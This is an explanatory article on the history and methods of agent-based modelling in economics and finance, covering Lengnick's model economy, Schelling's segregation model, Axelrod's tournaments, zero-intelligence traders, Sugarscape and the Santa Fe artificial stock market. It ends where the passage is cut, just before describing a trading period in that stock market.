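# Agent-based modelling in economics and finance, from simple rules to AI-driven agents

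## What an agent-based model of an economy is

An agent-based model (ABM) of an economy is a computer simulation of many decision-makers, usually households, firms and banks, each following its own rules. As the simulation steps through time, they trade with, hire and lend to one another, and the modeller adds up their actions to get unemployment, output or the price level. No equation sets these totals in advance. Economists use the method to study outcomes of interaction, such as crashes or business cycles, that they cannot get from equations simple enough to solve.

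An agent is a piece of software that stands for a person, a firm, a bank or another institution. Its state is the data it carries at a given moment, such as the money a household holds or the unsold stock in a firm's warehouse. A behavioural rule turns that state into an action. Axtell and Farmer's *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* gives examples ranging from the vague "seek greater utility" to the specific "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". Interaction is any contact through which one agent's action changes another's state, such as a sale or a job offer. The environment is whatever surrounds the agents, such as a map, a network of contacts or an interest rate.

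Two surveys give a good picture of the field as it stood in the early 2020s. Robert Axtell and J. Doyne Farmer circulated theirs as a working paper in June 2022, and the *Journal of Economic Literature* published it in March 2025. The other is by Leigh Tesfatsion, an economist at Iowa State University who in 1996 gave the method one of its names, agent-based computational economics (ACE). Her *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (2022) revises a version from November 2021 and came out in a Springer volume in 2023. Both surveys predate most work on agents whose decisions come from a large language model.

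### One month in a small economy

*Agent-based macroeconomics* (Lengnick, 2013) describes a model economy small enough to follow step by step, with 1,000 households, 100 firms, one kind of consumption good, and no bank or government. A month has 21 working days. A household's state is its money and its reservation wage, the pay it thinks it should get. A firm's state is its money, its stock, its price and the wage it offers. Each household buys from seven firms, works for at most one, and knows only those seven firms' prices. Firms have no information about their competitors.

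In Lengnick's model, firms want a stock of between a quarter of last month's demand and the whole of it. Suppose a firm faced demand for 600 units last month, has 700 in stock, charges 1.10 per unit and has a marginal cost of 1.00 (these numbers are invented). Its stock is above the upper limit of 600, so it picks a worker at random to dismiss, with a month's notice, and considers a price cut. It may cut the price only if the price is above 1.025 times marginal cost, as it is here, and then does so with a probability of 0.75. The size of the cut is drawn at random between zero and 2%, and a draw of 1.2% would lower the price to about 1.087. If the stock had been below the lower limit of 150, the firm would have opened a vacancy and considered a price rise instead.

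The price cut affects other agents when households shop around. Each month a household has a one-in-four chance of comparing one of its seven suppliers with a firm it does not yet buy from, and it switches if the other firm is at least 1% cheaper. Unemployed households visit up to five firms in search of a job that pays enough. Each household then decides how much to buy. If it has money *m* and its suppliers charge *P* on average, it plans to buy (*m*/*P*)^0.9 units, or *m*/*P* if that is less. A household that could afford 100 units plans to buy about 63, and one that could afford 1,000 about 501, so richer households save a larger share of their money.

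On each of the 21 days, the households, in random order, try to buy a day's share of their planned purchases, and go to another supplier if the first runs out. Each worker then adds three units to the employer's stock. At the end of the month, firms pay wages, keep a reserve worth 10% of the wage bill, and distribute the rest as profit, most of it to the households that already hold the most money. Anyone who has been out of work all month lowers their reservation wage by 10%, and the cycle repeats. The program had about 2,100 lines of code, according to sim4edu, a website that has rebuilt it for teaching.

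Lengnick ran the model for 7,000 months and discarded the first 1,000 to remove the influence of arbitrary starting values. In the remaining months, the number of employed households ranged from 957 to 1,000. In 95% of periods, households' unmet demand was less than 0.03% of their planned purchases. Employment also rose and fell in cycles without any outside shocks. The model matches real economies only partly, because its cycles look too regular and it lacks the very large firms found in real data.

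Other modellers have written different rules for similar agents. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013), a formula divides households' demand among firms, with one parameter for how strongly buyers respond to price. Firms in that model also take into account the average price in the economy, which Lengnick's firms cannot observe. Modellers still write rules by hand. In the baseline settings of *Inflation as an emergent phenomenon* (2026), firms adjust their expected production at a speed of 0.20, and worker households spend on average 85% of their income. Lengnick thinks this freedom to choose rules is the method's major weakness. Modellers who have to solve their equations must keep them few, but a programmer can keep adding rules until nobody can tell which rule caused which result.

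The modeller also chooses the order in which agents act. A program can activate every agent once per period, or draw agents at random so that some act twice and others not at all. Axtell and Farmer report that this choice changes the results of some models, and that almost no data exist on how often real people act.

### What standard models assume

Textbook macroeconomics, by contrast, often replaces the population with a representative agent, one imagined household or firm whose choices stand for everyone's. It assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are, on average, consistent with what the model produces. It also assumes market-clearing equilibrium, in which everyone who wants to buy or sell at current prices always can. In the traditional story, an auctioneer named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras finds these prices before anyone trades.

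Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the standard models of modern macroeconomics, combine households and firms that optimise over time with markets in equilibrium. Random external shocks, for example to technology or costs, make the economy fluctuate. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that forecasts several variables, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from their past values, without modelling households or firms. Forecasters often use a VAR as a benchmark for more elaborate models.

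Howitt (2007) argues in *Macroeconomics with Intelligent Autonomous Agents* that agent-based models differ from other economic models because their agents are autonomous. Many economists object that they have been building agent-based models all along, since their models also contain households and firms, and some contain many different ones. But a household in a market-clearing model cannot decide how much to buy until someone tells it the price that clears the market. Someone must therefore have already computed the equilibrium, and the model cannot describe what people do when the economy is out of equilibrium. Under some assumptions, a well-informed household could work out the price itself, but Howitt points out that every household could then act as the central planner and the economy would not need markets.

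Suppose farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the bigger harvest then pushes the price down, so that the price is 30 − 0.5*e*, where *e* is the price they expected. Under rational expectations, *e* equals the price, which gives a price of 20. Now suppose farmers expect last year's price instead. Starting from 21, the price goes to 19.5, then 20.25, then 19.875, and gradually approaches 20. If farmers respond more strongly, so that the price is 44 − 1.2*e*, the equilibrium is still 20, but the price goes from 21 to 18.8, 21.44 and 18.27, in ever wider swings. Assuming rational expectations gives 20 in both cases, while modelling the farmers' rule shows whether the price ever settles there. The result depends on which rule they follow, since farmers who moved their forecast only halfway towards the latest price would settle at 20 in both cases.

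Axtell and Farmer list 21 features of economic models, giving the standard abstraction and a more realistic alternative for each. Nine of them appear below, alongside Lengnick's choices.

| Feature | Standard abstraction | More realistic alternative | Lengnick's economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Representative | Many, ideally as many as in reality | 1,000 households, 100 firms |
| Behaviour | Rational, maximising | Purposive, adaptive, biased, short-sighted | Rules of thumb |
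| Learning | Individual, in simple forms | Taken from AI or behavioural science | None; the rules never change |
| Information | Centralised | Scattered among agents | Seven prices per household |
| Interaction | Everyone equally likely to meet | Social networks | A changing network of suppliers and employers |
| Markets | Auctioneer, one set of prices | Decentralised, local prices | Each firm sets its own price |
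| Firms | Single actors | Groups of many agents | Single actors |
| Source of change | Outside the economy | Inside the economy | Cycles without shocks |
| Solution | Equilibrium for each agent | Steady totals | Steady totals, while firms keep adjusting |

The standard column describes what graduate students learn. Research economists relax one or two of its entries all the time, as Axtell and Farmer acknowledge, but they stop there mostly because the mathematics becomes intractable. A simulation doesn't require solving the model mathematically, so a modeller can relax many entries together, though not necessarily all of them, and Lengnick did not. In the last row, equilibrium for every agent implies steady totals, but totals can also be steady while individual agents keep changing what they do, as happens in most agent-based models. Axtell and Farmer see the method mainly as a complement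 to conventional models.

### Tesfatsion's seven principles

Axtell and Farmer treat ACE and agent-based modelling as two names for one thing. Tesfatsion is stricter, and reserves her term for models that are agent-based all the way down. Her seven principles, in plain words, are these:

1. An agent is a piece of software in a simulated world, and its actions can affect what happens there.
2. An agent can represent almost anything: a person, a company, a central bank, the weather.
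3. What an agent tries to do at any moment depends only on its own state at that moment.
4. What agents actually do to one another depends only on the states of all the agents at that moment, with no outside coordinator.
5. The state of the world consists of the agents' states and nothing more.
6. Once the simulation has started, every event results from what agents have done before or are doing at the same time.
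7. The modeller sets the starting states and after that only watches.

These principles rule out an equilibrium imposed by the modeller. If the modeller assumes that the farmers' expected price equals the actual price, their planting in spring depends on a price that will exist only after the harvest. To find that price, the modeller has to consider all the periods of the model at once, whereas an agent has to act on its current state. The principles also rule out the auctioneer, who coordinates everyone from outside.

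Agents may still happen to reach equilibrium, as Lengnick's roughly do, and Tesfatsion wants economists to treat equilibrium as a hypothesis that these models can test. The agents don't have to be simple. She calls it a misconception that they cannot be as rational as real decision-makers, and the methods she lists for them range from basic trial-and-error learning to deep neural networks.

Under Tesfatsion's standard, random shocks must also come from agents inside the model. A modeller who wants bad harvests, for example, could add a weather agent with its own random numbers. Plenty of useful work doesn't meet this standard. In one experiment, Lengnick raised the amount of money in a running simulation by 5% from outside the model. To meet the standard, he would have had to include a central bank that did it.

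### What a run proves

Axtell and Farmer describe each run as a "sufficiency theorem", a term they take from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. If agents start in states *S* and follow behaviours *B*, then after *N* interactions they will be in new states *S′* = *B*(*S*, *N*). The run proves that these starting states and behaviours are enough to produce this outcome. This holds even for a model with many random draws, because a computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same run.

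Agent-based models make clean experiments possible. Lengnick ran his economy twice with the same random numbers, but in one run a single household cut its spending by 5% for one day. The two histories were practically identical for years, but about a century later one economy was in a boom and the other in a slump. The average level of employment and the size and length of the cycles had not changed. A single run is therefore poor evidence of when a recession will come, but better evidence of how deep recessions tend to be.

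Modellers repeat runs with different random seeds to separate the effect of a rule or policy from chance. To test the effect of adding 5% more money, Lengnick compared 2,500 pairs of runs. When the money was added in a recession, production rose by up to 2.5% on average, peaking after three years. In a boom, the extra money had no significant effect for the first three years.

New random seeds only test whether a result depends on chance, however, and it may still depend on one parameter. In Lengnick's model, unemployed households lower their reservation wage by 10% a month. When he ran it with unemployed households that never accept a lower wage, unemployment went above 50%. A run also cannot show that its rules are the only ones that would work. Axtell and Farmer cite Gary Becker's 1962 demonstration that buyers who behave at random can produce a downward-sloping demand curve, just as careful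 maximisers do, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which kind of buyer produced it.

Critics complain that simulations produce examples, while mathematics produces theorems. Tesfatsion has two replies, one of which she takes from Judd's *Computationally Intensive Analyses in Economics* (2006). Judd argues that a theorem is itself just a collection of examples, and that the relevance and robustness of examples matter more than their number. This seems only half right. We can prove with algebra that a market of farmers who expect last year's price will settle down from any starting price whenever the number in front of *e* is between -1 and 1. Someone who simulated a hundred cases between 0.1 and 0.9 would see only calm markets and wouldn't learn that they stop settling down at 1. Judd's point is much stronger when the choice is between examples from a realistic model and a theorem about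 an unrealistic one.

Her other reply is that many proofs work by contradiction, so they can establish that something exists without producing it, whereas a simulation has to produce its outcome. In economics, for example, the classic proofs that market-clearing prices exist rest on fixed-point theorems and don't explain how a market would find those prices. Axtell and Farmer note that computing such fixed points is intractable in general.

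Axtell and Farmer sort agent-based models by how they use data, which largely determines how relevant an example is. Some models are purely theoretical and illustrate a mechanism or a rough pattern. Others reproduce aggregate statistics quantitatively. The most ambitious use data on individual people or firms to determine how each agent behaves, and Axtell and Farmer thought this work was still at an early stage. Tesfatsion's ideal is for modellers to check a model's starting data, its rules, its fit to the past and its forecasts. Lengnick's model economy is closest to the theoretical kind, because he took most of its rules from earlier models and most of the patterns he matched are qualitative.

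## 1957 to 1996: first simulations, simple traders and artificial societies

Economists began to simulate individual households and firms in the late 1950s, when digital computers were new. They had different aims, and most did not think they were founding a method, which got its name almost forty years later.

### Households from surveys, firms from rules

The American economist Guy Orcutt wanted to better predict the effects of government policies. In *A new type of socio-economic system*, Orcutt (1957) complained that existing models had "proved to be of rather limited predictive usefulness". He proposed what became known as microsimulation. The modeller takes a representative sample of real households, stores each one as a separate record, and updates every record in a series of time steps. What happens to a household at each step depends partly on its past and partly on a random draw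 from a table of probabilities.

A small example shows why Orcutt distrusted averages. Suppose a tax takes 20% of income above 20,000, and one household earns 10,000 while another earns 50,000. The first pays nothing and the second pays 6,000. Two average households, earning 30,000 each, would pay a total of 4,000. A model with a representative household therefore misses a third of the revenue and can't show who pays it.

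But Orcutt's households had little effect on one another. *Back to the future* (Richiardi, van de Ven and Bronka, 2023) describes the same limit in MOSART, a microsimulation of the whole Norwegian population that the government uses for pension projections. A typical microsimulation of households takes wages and prices from outside the model, so if a reform sent a million people to look for work, wages in the model would not change. Orcutt also lacked tools and had to code each building block of his models separately. The US National Academies later judged that the potential he foresaw in 1961 had largely gone unrealised.

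In the 1970s, two economists built simulated economies whose members interacted. In Barbara Bergmann's model of the United States, workers, firms, banks, the government and the central bank dealt with one another every simulated week. Gunnar Eliasson's model of Sweden simulated real firms using their actual balance sheets. Both would count as agent-based models today, though Bergmann and Eliasson called them microsimulations. But Bergmann needed more than 15 years to finish hers, and Eliasson finished his only because IBM gave him two years of unlimited programming and computer support. Most later microsimulators followed Orcutt and concentrated on households.

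At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, meanwhile, Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March studied a particular firm in great depth to learn how firms really make decisions. In *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm*, Cyert, Feigenbaum and March (1959) wrote a duopoly, a market with two sellers, as a computer program. Like Lengnick's firms half a century later, firms in the Carnegie tradition mostly follow rules of thumb instead of maximising profit. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* compares a later version with eight stylised facts, or regularities found across many data sets, about markets with few sellers. The model's output was consistent with five of them and partly consistent with two more. The Carnegie model described decisions inside a firm in detail, but it had too few firms to represent an economy.

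### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Thomas Schelling was trying to understand how American cities become racially segregated. His model had many agents and very simple rules, and at first he ran it without a computer. At home he scattered zinc and copper coins, representing residents, over a 16 by 16 board and left about a fifth of the squares empty. He and his twelve-year-old then moved each discontented resident to a square with the neighbours that resident wanted.

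Axtell and Farmer show a version on a 50 by 50 grid with equal numbers of red and blue agents. An agent is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, so it can be content in the minority. A discontented agent moves to any empty square where it would be content.

Most agents are content from the start. If each of an agent's eight neighbours is equally likely to be red or blue, the chance that fewer than three share its colour is 37/256, or about 14%. Empty squares make it somewhat higher. But when a discontented red agent leaves a mostly blue area, its red neighbours each lose a neighbour of their own colour. Those that had exactly three now have two, so they leave too. Wherever they settle, they make the surrounding empty squares more acceptable to other reds. The grid ends up highly segregated, although no agent wanted that.

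A mixed arrangement in which the colours alternate as on a chessboard would satisfy almost everyone, because every agent away from the edges would have four neighbours of its own colour, on the diagonals. But agents who move one by one to suit themselves are very unlikely to arrive at it because, as Axtell and Farmer explain, many more arrangements resemble the segregated outcome than an integrated one.

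Axtell and Farmer set the simulated grid beside a map of Buffalo, New York, from the 2010 census and point out the "gross similarity". This is weak evidence about what caused segregation in Buffalo, because discrimination by landlords or differences in income could also produce patches on a map. Schelling's model proves that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that Buffalo's residents had none.

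The sociologist James Sakoda had earlier developed a "checkerboard model of social interaction" that includes Schelling's model as a special case. It grew out of his 1949 dissertation and appeared in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Schelling's long account of his own model followed in the second. Economists remember Schelling's model rather than Sakoda's, probably because Schelling's is much simpler.

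### Tournaments and grids

In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan invited people to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But when the same players meet repeatedly, so many strategies can be in equilibrium that game theory gives little idea of which to expect. Axelrod had every program play every other to find out.

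The winner was tit-for-tat, a short program from Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with new entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat can win a tournament without beating any opponent head-to-head. Over ten rounds against a program that always defects, it scores 9 and the defector 14. But two tit-for-tat programs score 30 each against one another, while two defectors score only 10 each. In a tournament with two of each, a tit-for-tat program totals 48 points and a defector 38. The result depends on who else has entered, and if one tit-for-tat program played against three defectors, the defectors would score higher.

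Martin Nowak and Robert May asked in 1992 whether location could sustain cooperation among players with no memory. Each player occupied a square on a grid and either always cooperated or always defected. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that in each round, players add up their points from games with all their neighbours and, in this version, themselves. Every player then simultaneously adopts the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood.

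Suppose two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets 1.9 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Put one defector in the middle of a grid of cooperators:

1. The defector scores 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, and no cooperator scores more than 9. All eight of its neighbours copy it, which makes a three-by-three block of defectors.
2. Each corner of the block touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, still more than 9. Every cooperator next to the block touches a corner, so the block grows to five by five.
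3. A cooperator facing the middle of a side now touches no corner. The defectors it does touch score only 5.7, while cooperators behind it score 9, so it goes on cooperating.

The square then breaks up into elaborate symmetrical patterns in which both types survive indefinitely. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators always settles at the same level, whatever the starting arrangement. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took these results as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation.

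Huberman and Glance repeated the experiment in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, again starting with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid. Changing all players at once reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. When they instead let at most one player change at a time, so that each player faced a slightly different grid from the one before, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They argued that the cooperation was a product of the program, because most societies have no global clock that makes everybody act in unison.

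Axtell and Farmer overstate the case when they write that any relaxation of simultaneous updating destroys the cooperation Nowak and May found. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation returned when players acted on out-of-date scores, and that longer delays brought more of it. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes that they had tested one particular game. In Snowdrift, a related game in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, updating players one by one can either raise or lower cooperation. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes work by Grilo and Correia, who gradually varied the degree of synchrony between these two ways of updating and found that cooperation could change abruptly. Nowak and May's result was fragile, but updating players one at a time is not automatically the right choice either.

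### Who acts when

Most agent-based modellers now activate one or a few agents at a time, so they must choose the order. Axtell and Farmer describe three common schemes. The figures in the table are for a population of 1,000 agents.

| Scheme | How it works | Actions per period | Agents who miss a given period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every agent acts once, in an order that the program reshuffles regularly | 1,000 | None |
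| Random | The program draws an agent 1,000 times, and any agent can come up each time | 1,000 | About 37% |
| Poisson clock | Each agent waits a random, exponentially distributed time between actions | About 1,000, usually within 60 or so | About 37% |

Lengnick's shoppers follow the uniform scheme, each acting once a day in random order. Under random activation, about 5% of agents would go three periods in a row without acting. That hardly matters if a period is a second of trading, but it matters a good deal if the period is a month and the agents are households buying food. Game theorists have favoured the Poisson clock because its mathematics is tractable, but that is not evidence that people behave that way. In some market models, agents decide when to bid.

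### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much intelligence traders need for a market to work. They studied the double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asks at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people in such auctions quickly reach the competitive equilibrium price, where supply equals demand, even though nobody knows what the good is worth to anyone else. The obvious explanation was that people are clever and want to make money, so Gode and Sunder tested it by replacing the people with programs that had no intelligence and did not seek profit.

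Six programs were buyers and six were sellers. The experimenters gave each buyer a value for every unit it could buy, and each seller a cost for every unit it could sell. A trader's profit on a unit was the difference between the price and its value or cost. Unconstrained traders chose random prices up to 200. Constrained traders also chose at random, but a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind had any memory. After every trade, the auction cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, and the traders drew new ones. Graduate business students traded under the same rules, but their periods lasted four minutes instead of the programs' 30 seconds.

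Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports averages of 97.6% for the students, 98.7% for the constrained random traders and 78.3% for the unconstrained ones. Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and cognitive abilities had at best a second-order effect on efficiency.

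A small auction shows where the efficiency comes from. Ann values the good at 150 and Bob at 70. Carl can supply one unit at a cost of 50, and Dora one at a cost of 130. Joint profit is highest, at 100, if Ann buys from Carl while Bob and Dora do not trade. To keep the arithmetic short, the example pairs a random buyer with a random seller. Each names a random price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. This repeats until no more trades are possible.

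Without the constraint, every pair has the same chance of trading, so both buyers eventually buy and both sellers eventually sell. The buyers' values add up to 220 and the sellers' costs to 180, so the total profit is 40 and efficiency is 40%, whoever trades with whom.

With the constraint, Bob can never buy from Dora, since he bids at most 70 and she asks at least 130. Ann bids between 0 and 150 and Carl asks between 50 and 200, so they strike a deal in 22% of their meetings. Ann and Dora agree in only 2% of theirs, as do Bob and Carl. The first trade is therefore between Ann and Carl about 85% of the time, and Bob and Dora then stay out. In the remaining cases, Ann trades with Dora and Bob with Carl, and total profit is again 40. Average efficiency is about 91%. The constraint prevents trades that lose money and also makes the most valuable trade likely to happen first, even though no trader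 is looking for it.

Gode and Sunder called the rule against trading at a loss a budget constraint and credited the high efficiency to the discipline of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the rule is not a budget constraint. An exchange can stop Bob from bidding money he doesn't have, but not from bidding 140 for something worth 70 to him, because only Bob knows what the good is worth to him. His own refusal to make a loss holds him back, and that is a modest form of rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right, since both kinds of random trader faced the same auction rules and only those who refused losses were highly efficient.

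The rules still matter. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines a version in which traders do not draw new prices after every trade. Refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough to make the outcome efficient, and learning sharply improves efficiency.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the random traders' prices converge. Prices tend to settle within a trading period because the most valuable units usually trade early, leaving the remaining traders less room to bid, but the process starts again each period. The typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 when Gjerstad and Shachat used traders who estimate an offer's chance of success from recent bids, asks and trades. Traders therefore need some learning to produce humanlike prices, but only a little.

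Simulations with random traders have explained some puzzling results from experiments with people. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, yet in experiments in 1981 such ceilings pushed prices down. Economists had attributed this to people changing their strategies. Gode and Sunder found in 2004 that prices also fall when traders act randomly, simply because the ceiling cuts off the highest bids and asks. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder's simulations reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier researchers had reported. Later modellers of stock exchanges similarly used random orders as a baseline.

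Random traders do not find the equilibrium price in every market. Duffy describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which buyers and sellers got a new unit to trade whenever they had used one up. The most valuable trades then never run out, so nothing narrows the range of bids. People still found the equilibrium price, but the random traders' prices wandered. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues that only some market outcomes are sensitive to how intelligent traders are.

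### Cliff and Bruten's objection

*Zero is Not Enough*, by the AI researchers Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, shows that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. If every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 150, and there are more sellers than buyers, competition should drive the price down to 50. But constrained sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for much more. If pairs meet at random, as in the auction with Ann and Bob, the average price is about 100, twice the equilibrium. Gode and Sunder's markets were close enough to symmetric for the average price to be near equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten tried four shapes of supply and demand, and prices converged only in the one that resembled Gode and Sunder's.

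Their remedy was the "zero-intelligence plus" (ZIP) trader, which aims for a profit margin and adjusts it in response to the latest bids, asks and trades. For example, a seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% asks for 70, and can cut the margin if buyers are paying less elsewhere. ZIP traders remember very little and are much simpler than the classifier systems (evolving sets of if-then rules) in some other models of the 1990s, but they came closer to equilibrium in the three markets where random traders had failed. Duffy calls the comparisons with Smith's human data encouraging, but notes that nobody had yet tested in detail whether people adjust their margins this way.

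### Sugarscape

Double auctions make the best bid and ask public. Sugarscape, the artificial society in Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, lacks even these public quotes. Its agents move around a grid where sugar and spice grow. They consume some of both every period and die if they run out of either. In the version with trade, they barter with neighbouring agents.

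Each agent works out how much spice it would give up for a unit of sugar, which depends on how long its stocks of each would last. Suppose two neighbours consume both goods at the same rate. One has 5 sugar and 20 spice, so it values a unit of sugar at 4 spice. The other has 10 of each and values sugar at 1 spice. They trade at the geometric mean of the two valuations, √(4 × 1) = 2 spice per sugar. The first agent now has 6 sugar and 18 spice, and the second has 9 and 12. Their valuations are now 3 and 1.33, the mean is still 2, and they trade again. A third trade would leave the first agent valuing sugar less than the second does, so they stop.

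A pair elsewhere on the grid, with valuations of 1 and 0.25, would trade at 0.5. Sugarscape therefore has many prices at once, and no auctioneer to reconcile them. Prices converged over time when agents lived forever and had fixed tastes, but stayed scattered when agents died and newcomers replaced them, or when tastes changed.

When prices are scattered, two agents who start with the same tastes and goods can end up unequally well off because one happened to meet better trading partners. Duncan Foley called this horizontal inequality, and he and Peter Albin had studied it in an earlier model of decentralised trade. Standard theory rules it out because an auctioneer would give identical agents identical prices. On the other hand, Axtell later proved that the computation decentralised trade requires grows only in proportion to the number of agents and to the square of the number of goods,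 whereas no comparably fast method is known for finding an auctioneer's prices.

Axtell and Farmer regard scattered prices as a strength because real prices also vary from place to place, but they add that the spread in a model should match the spread in reality. Sugarscape was not built from market data. Duffy criticises more broadly the approach that Epstein and Axtell made popular, which is to take a pattern such as unequal wealth and ask "can you grow it?" He agrees that growing a pattern gives one kind of understanding, but objects that modellers often described the real pattern only loosely and seldom had evidence that people follow their agents' rules. He recommends laboratory experiments as a source of such evidence, and gives Gode and Sunder's study, with its human control group, as an example.

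### A name for the method

Tesfatsion came to agent-based modelling through Axelrod's tournaments. Around 1985 a doctoral student showed her a *Scientific American* essay about them by Douglas Hofstadter. She was struck by how hard the results were to predict, even when the programs contained no randomness, and by how the programs came to display something like trust and deception. She was working on numerical methods at the time and took several years to change direction.

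In June 1996 she organised an informal meeting after a conference on computational economics in Geneva, to discuss how to promote the approach among economists. Eighteen people signed the attendance sheet, including Axtell. A month later she started a website called Agent-Based Economics. Colleagues soon warned her that theorists would dismiss the name, objecting that their own models were already "agent-based". Howitt would answer the same objection a decade later. In August she changed the name to Agent-based Computational Economics.

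The new word also helped by linking her project to the Society for Computational Economics, founded the year before. The society soon made ACE one of its special interest groups, which put ACE in a position to get sessions at the society's annual conference.

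## 1994 to 2000: artificial stock markets

Gode and Sunder told each trader in their auctions what a unit was worth, but the value of a share depends on future dividends and on what other people will pay for it later. Anyone who simulates a stock market therefore has to decide how traders make forecasts. Several groups built such simulations in the 1990s, partly to explain features of real share prices that standard theory explained badly.

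### Fat tails and clustered volatility

The return on a share is its percentage gain or loss over a period. Returns in most markets have fat tails: extreme gains and losses are much more common than in a normal distribution (the bell curve). If daily returns were normal with a standard deviation of 1%, a move of more than 5% in either direction would happen about once in 7,000 years. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Economists often measure fat tails by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extremes are more common.

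Markets also show clustered volatility. Large moves tend to follow large moves and quiet days tend to follow quiet days, although yesterday's return is almost useless for predicting whether today's will be a gain or a loss. Trading volume is high and also comes in bursts.

If investors have rational expectations, prices move only when news arrives, so these patterns would have to come from the news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, tested this on American data. They used vector autoregressions to isolate the unexpected part of seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production and inflation. These surprises explained only about a fifth of the variance of monthly returns between 1926 and 1985, and even with looser methods it was hard to explain more than a third. Political news mostly had modest effects, though the market fell 6.62% on the Monday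 after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955.

Cutler and his co-authors also started with the largest daily moves and looked up the explanations in the next day's *New York Times*. Axtell and Farmer report that only about a third of the 100 largest moves between 1946 and 1987 coincided with real news. The 100 is probably a mistake, since the finance site Novel Investor says the paper examined 50. For the crash of October 1987, the newspaper cited worries about the dollar and the deficit, which were already familiar.

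Deciding what counts as real news takes judgement, and traders may know things that reporters miss. Cutler and colleagues also acknowledged that their economic series leave out changes in expectations about the distant future. Even so, it is hard to think of any information that could have wiped out a fifth of the value of American companies in one day without anyone being able to name it.

### The El Farol problem

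In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) used a bar to explain why even clever people can be unable to form rational expectations. W. Brian Arthur was an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico, and he based the example on El Farol, a Santa Fe bar that had Irish music on Thursdays. In the example, 100 people each decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult one another and know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a small crowd and nobody goes if they all expect a large one.

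Arthur's simulated bar-goers reason by induction. Each has a fixed set of forecasting rules, drawn at random from several dozen, and acts on whichever has been most accurate recently. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A rule that repeats last week's figure predicts 35, so anyone using it goes. A rule that mirrors last week's figure around 50 predicts 65, and a rule that assumes a five-week cycle predicts 76, so people using either of these stay at home.

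Average attendance converged to 60 in all of Arthur's experiments. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, but individuals kept changing which rule they used. Arthur argued that if 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people for long enough, only 30 people would come, and rules that predicted about 30 would gain followers. He admitted that this argument would not be easy to make mathematically exact. It also requires some variety among the rules, since if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

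An average of 60 is weak evidence that people reason this way. If everyone ignored the past and attended with a probability of 60%, average attendance would also be 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. But Arthur showed that people with crude, differing rules can arrive at a sensible average without anyone working it out for them.

### How the Santa Fe market works

Stock traders have a similar problem. To forecast next month's price, a trader has to forecast what others will then expect the price to be the month after, and so on without end. If all traders share one model and know that they share it, they can work out all these expectations at once. If their models differ, they have no logical way to work them out, however intelligent they are.

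The Santa Fe market grew out of a disagreement, according to Ehrentreich's *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (2004). The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent claimed that artificially intelligent traders would quickly learn the rational expectations equilibrium. Arthur and John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, doubted this, and in 1989 they began building a market to test the claim.

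*Artificial economic life* (Palmer, Arthur and colleagues, 1994) describes the first version of the Santa Fe artificial stock market, in which each trader offered to buy or sell one share at an announced price. If there were 100 buyers and 50 sellers, each buyer got half a share, and the price then rose in proportion to the excess demand. LeBaron (2002), in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, recalls that the results depended heavily on the size of this adjustment. If it was too small, the price trended for long periods, and if it was too large, the market swung between excess demand and excess supply.

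The later and better-known version comes from Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*. It has 25 traders, 25 shares of one stock, and a bond that pays a fixed rate of interest. Each period goes as follows:

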